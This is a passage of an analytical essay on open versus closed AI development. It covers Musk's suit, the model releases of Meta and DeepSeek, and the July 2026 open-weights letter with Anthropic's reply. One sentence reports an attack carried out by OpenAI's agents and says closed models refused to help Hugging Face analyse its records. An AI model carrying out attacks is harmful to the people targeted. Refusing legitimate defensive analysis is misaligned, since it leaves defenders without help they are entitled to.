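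Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had promised Musk to be open, or whether it had broken such a promise. The founders' emails weaken Musk's case on the first question, since he answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needn't share its science, though a one-word reply doesn't prove what conditions he had attached to his money. Even a victory for Musk would have settled only what OpenAI owed a donor, not whether open research makes AI safer.

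### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. OpenAI's founders had started it partly to stop Google from monopolising AI, and Google's open research helped them do so. This is good evidence that publishing research can prevent a monopoly, but also that a leading company can lose its advantage by publishing, as Bostrom argued.

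The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, largely for competitive reasons, had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Six months is a long delay in a field where the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Meta became more open while Google and OpenAI became less so. In 2022 it gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B, its counterpart to GPT-3, and in 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, a condition that restricted Meta's largest competitors and didn't address criminal use. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that Meta, unlike closed developers, didn't depend on selling access to its models. A year later, he wrote that superintelligence would raise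 new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By then Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI, so it had more to lose by giving its models away.

DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to use commercially, along with a paper on the reinforcement learning it used to train the model. Other Chinese companies also released strong open models, and by July 2026 China dominated the category, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that Chinese industrial policy and state subsidies partly explain these releases, but says that any such conclusion involves speculation.

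In these few cases, companies tended to be more open when they were behind. A follower can attract users and researchers by releasing its model weights for free, while a leader that does the same mostly helps its rivals. If the pattern holds, the developers closest to advanced AI will be the least open, and Hibbard thought openness mattered most among them.

### Open weights without open research

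OpenAI's founders proposed in 2015 that researchers should publish papers, blog posts and code. Current disputes are mostly about model weights, which people can download, run and adapt without learning how the developer made the model. A developer can also publish its methods while keeping the weights private.

| Model | What the developer published about making it | Who could download the weights |
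|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | A paper on the method | Anyone, after nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A paper on the method | Not the public |
| OPT-175B (2022) | The code and a daily log of the training | Approved researchers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results, but almost nothing about the training | Not the public |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | A paper on the main training method | Anyone |
| gpt-oss (2025) | The design, but not the training data | Anyone |

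Releasing a model's weights spreads the use of AI more widely than publishing a paper does, because few people can turn a paper into a working model. It does less to spread the ability to build the next model. A hospital can run an open model without relying on OpenAI, but it still needs some developer to build a better one. Releasing weights therefore partly serves the founders' aim of distributing AI broadly, and it adds fewer frontier developers than publishing everything would.

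### The letter of July 2026

For several years, the American government mostly tolerated or encouraged open-weight models. In July 2024, the Department of Commerce recommended that officials monitor the models' risks but not yet restrict them. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology.

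According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories after Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, continued to defend open weights.

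On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that nobody can control weights after their release, but thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the recent attack by OpenAI's agents, commercial closed models refused to help, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

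OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open weights. OpenAI's spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness, so signing wasn't a complete reversal. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, since the signatories asked the government to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and tools but didn't promise to release any weights or publish any research themselves.

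Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that it would be irrelevant whether such a government released the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

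He doubted the signatories' claim that open models help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where defences take years to prepare. He thought tests before release should settle such questions, and that the tests would have to be global and include China.

The same test could still affect the two kinds of model very differently. Suppose testers find that a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A company that sells access can block those requests and watch for suspicious users. A developer of open weights has to remove the ability so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in, which may be impossible. Astral Codex Ten calls Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, a rule against releasing dangerous weights could stop the release of the best open models without anyone calling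 it a ban. That might be the right result, but Anthropic's supporters should acknowledge that it is likely.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that academics like him support open models partly because their research depends on them. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments more carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

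Artzi thinks the debate neglects who will pay. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and energy. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per job to run. A company that keeps the weights private can charge $3 a job and recover its investment after 250 million jobs. If it releases them, anyone with enough chips can offer the same service for slightly more than $1, and the company may never get its money back.

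Open models therefore need a sponsor that benefits in some other way, such as a chip maker, a state or a company with profits from another business. Distillation can make them cheaper, but open developers who rely on it depend on closed companies to pay for part of their progress.
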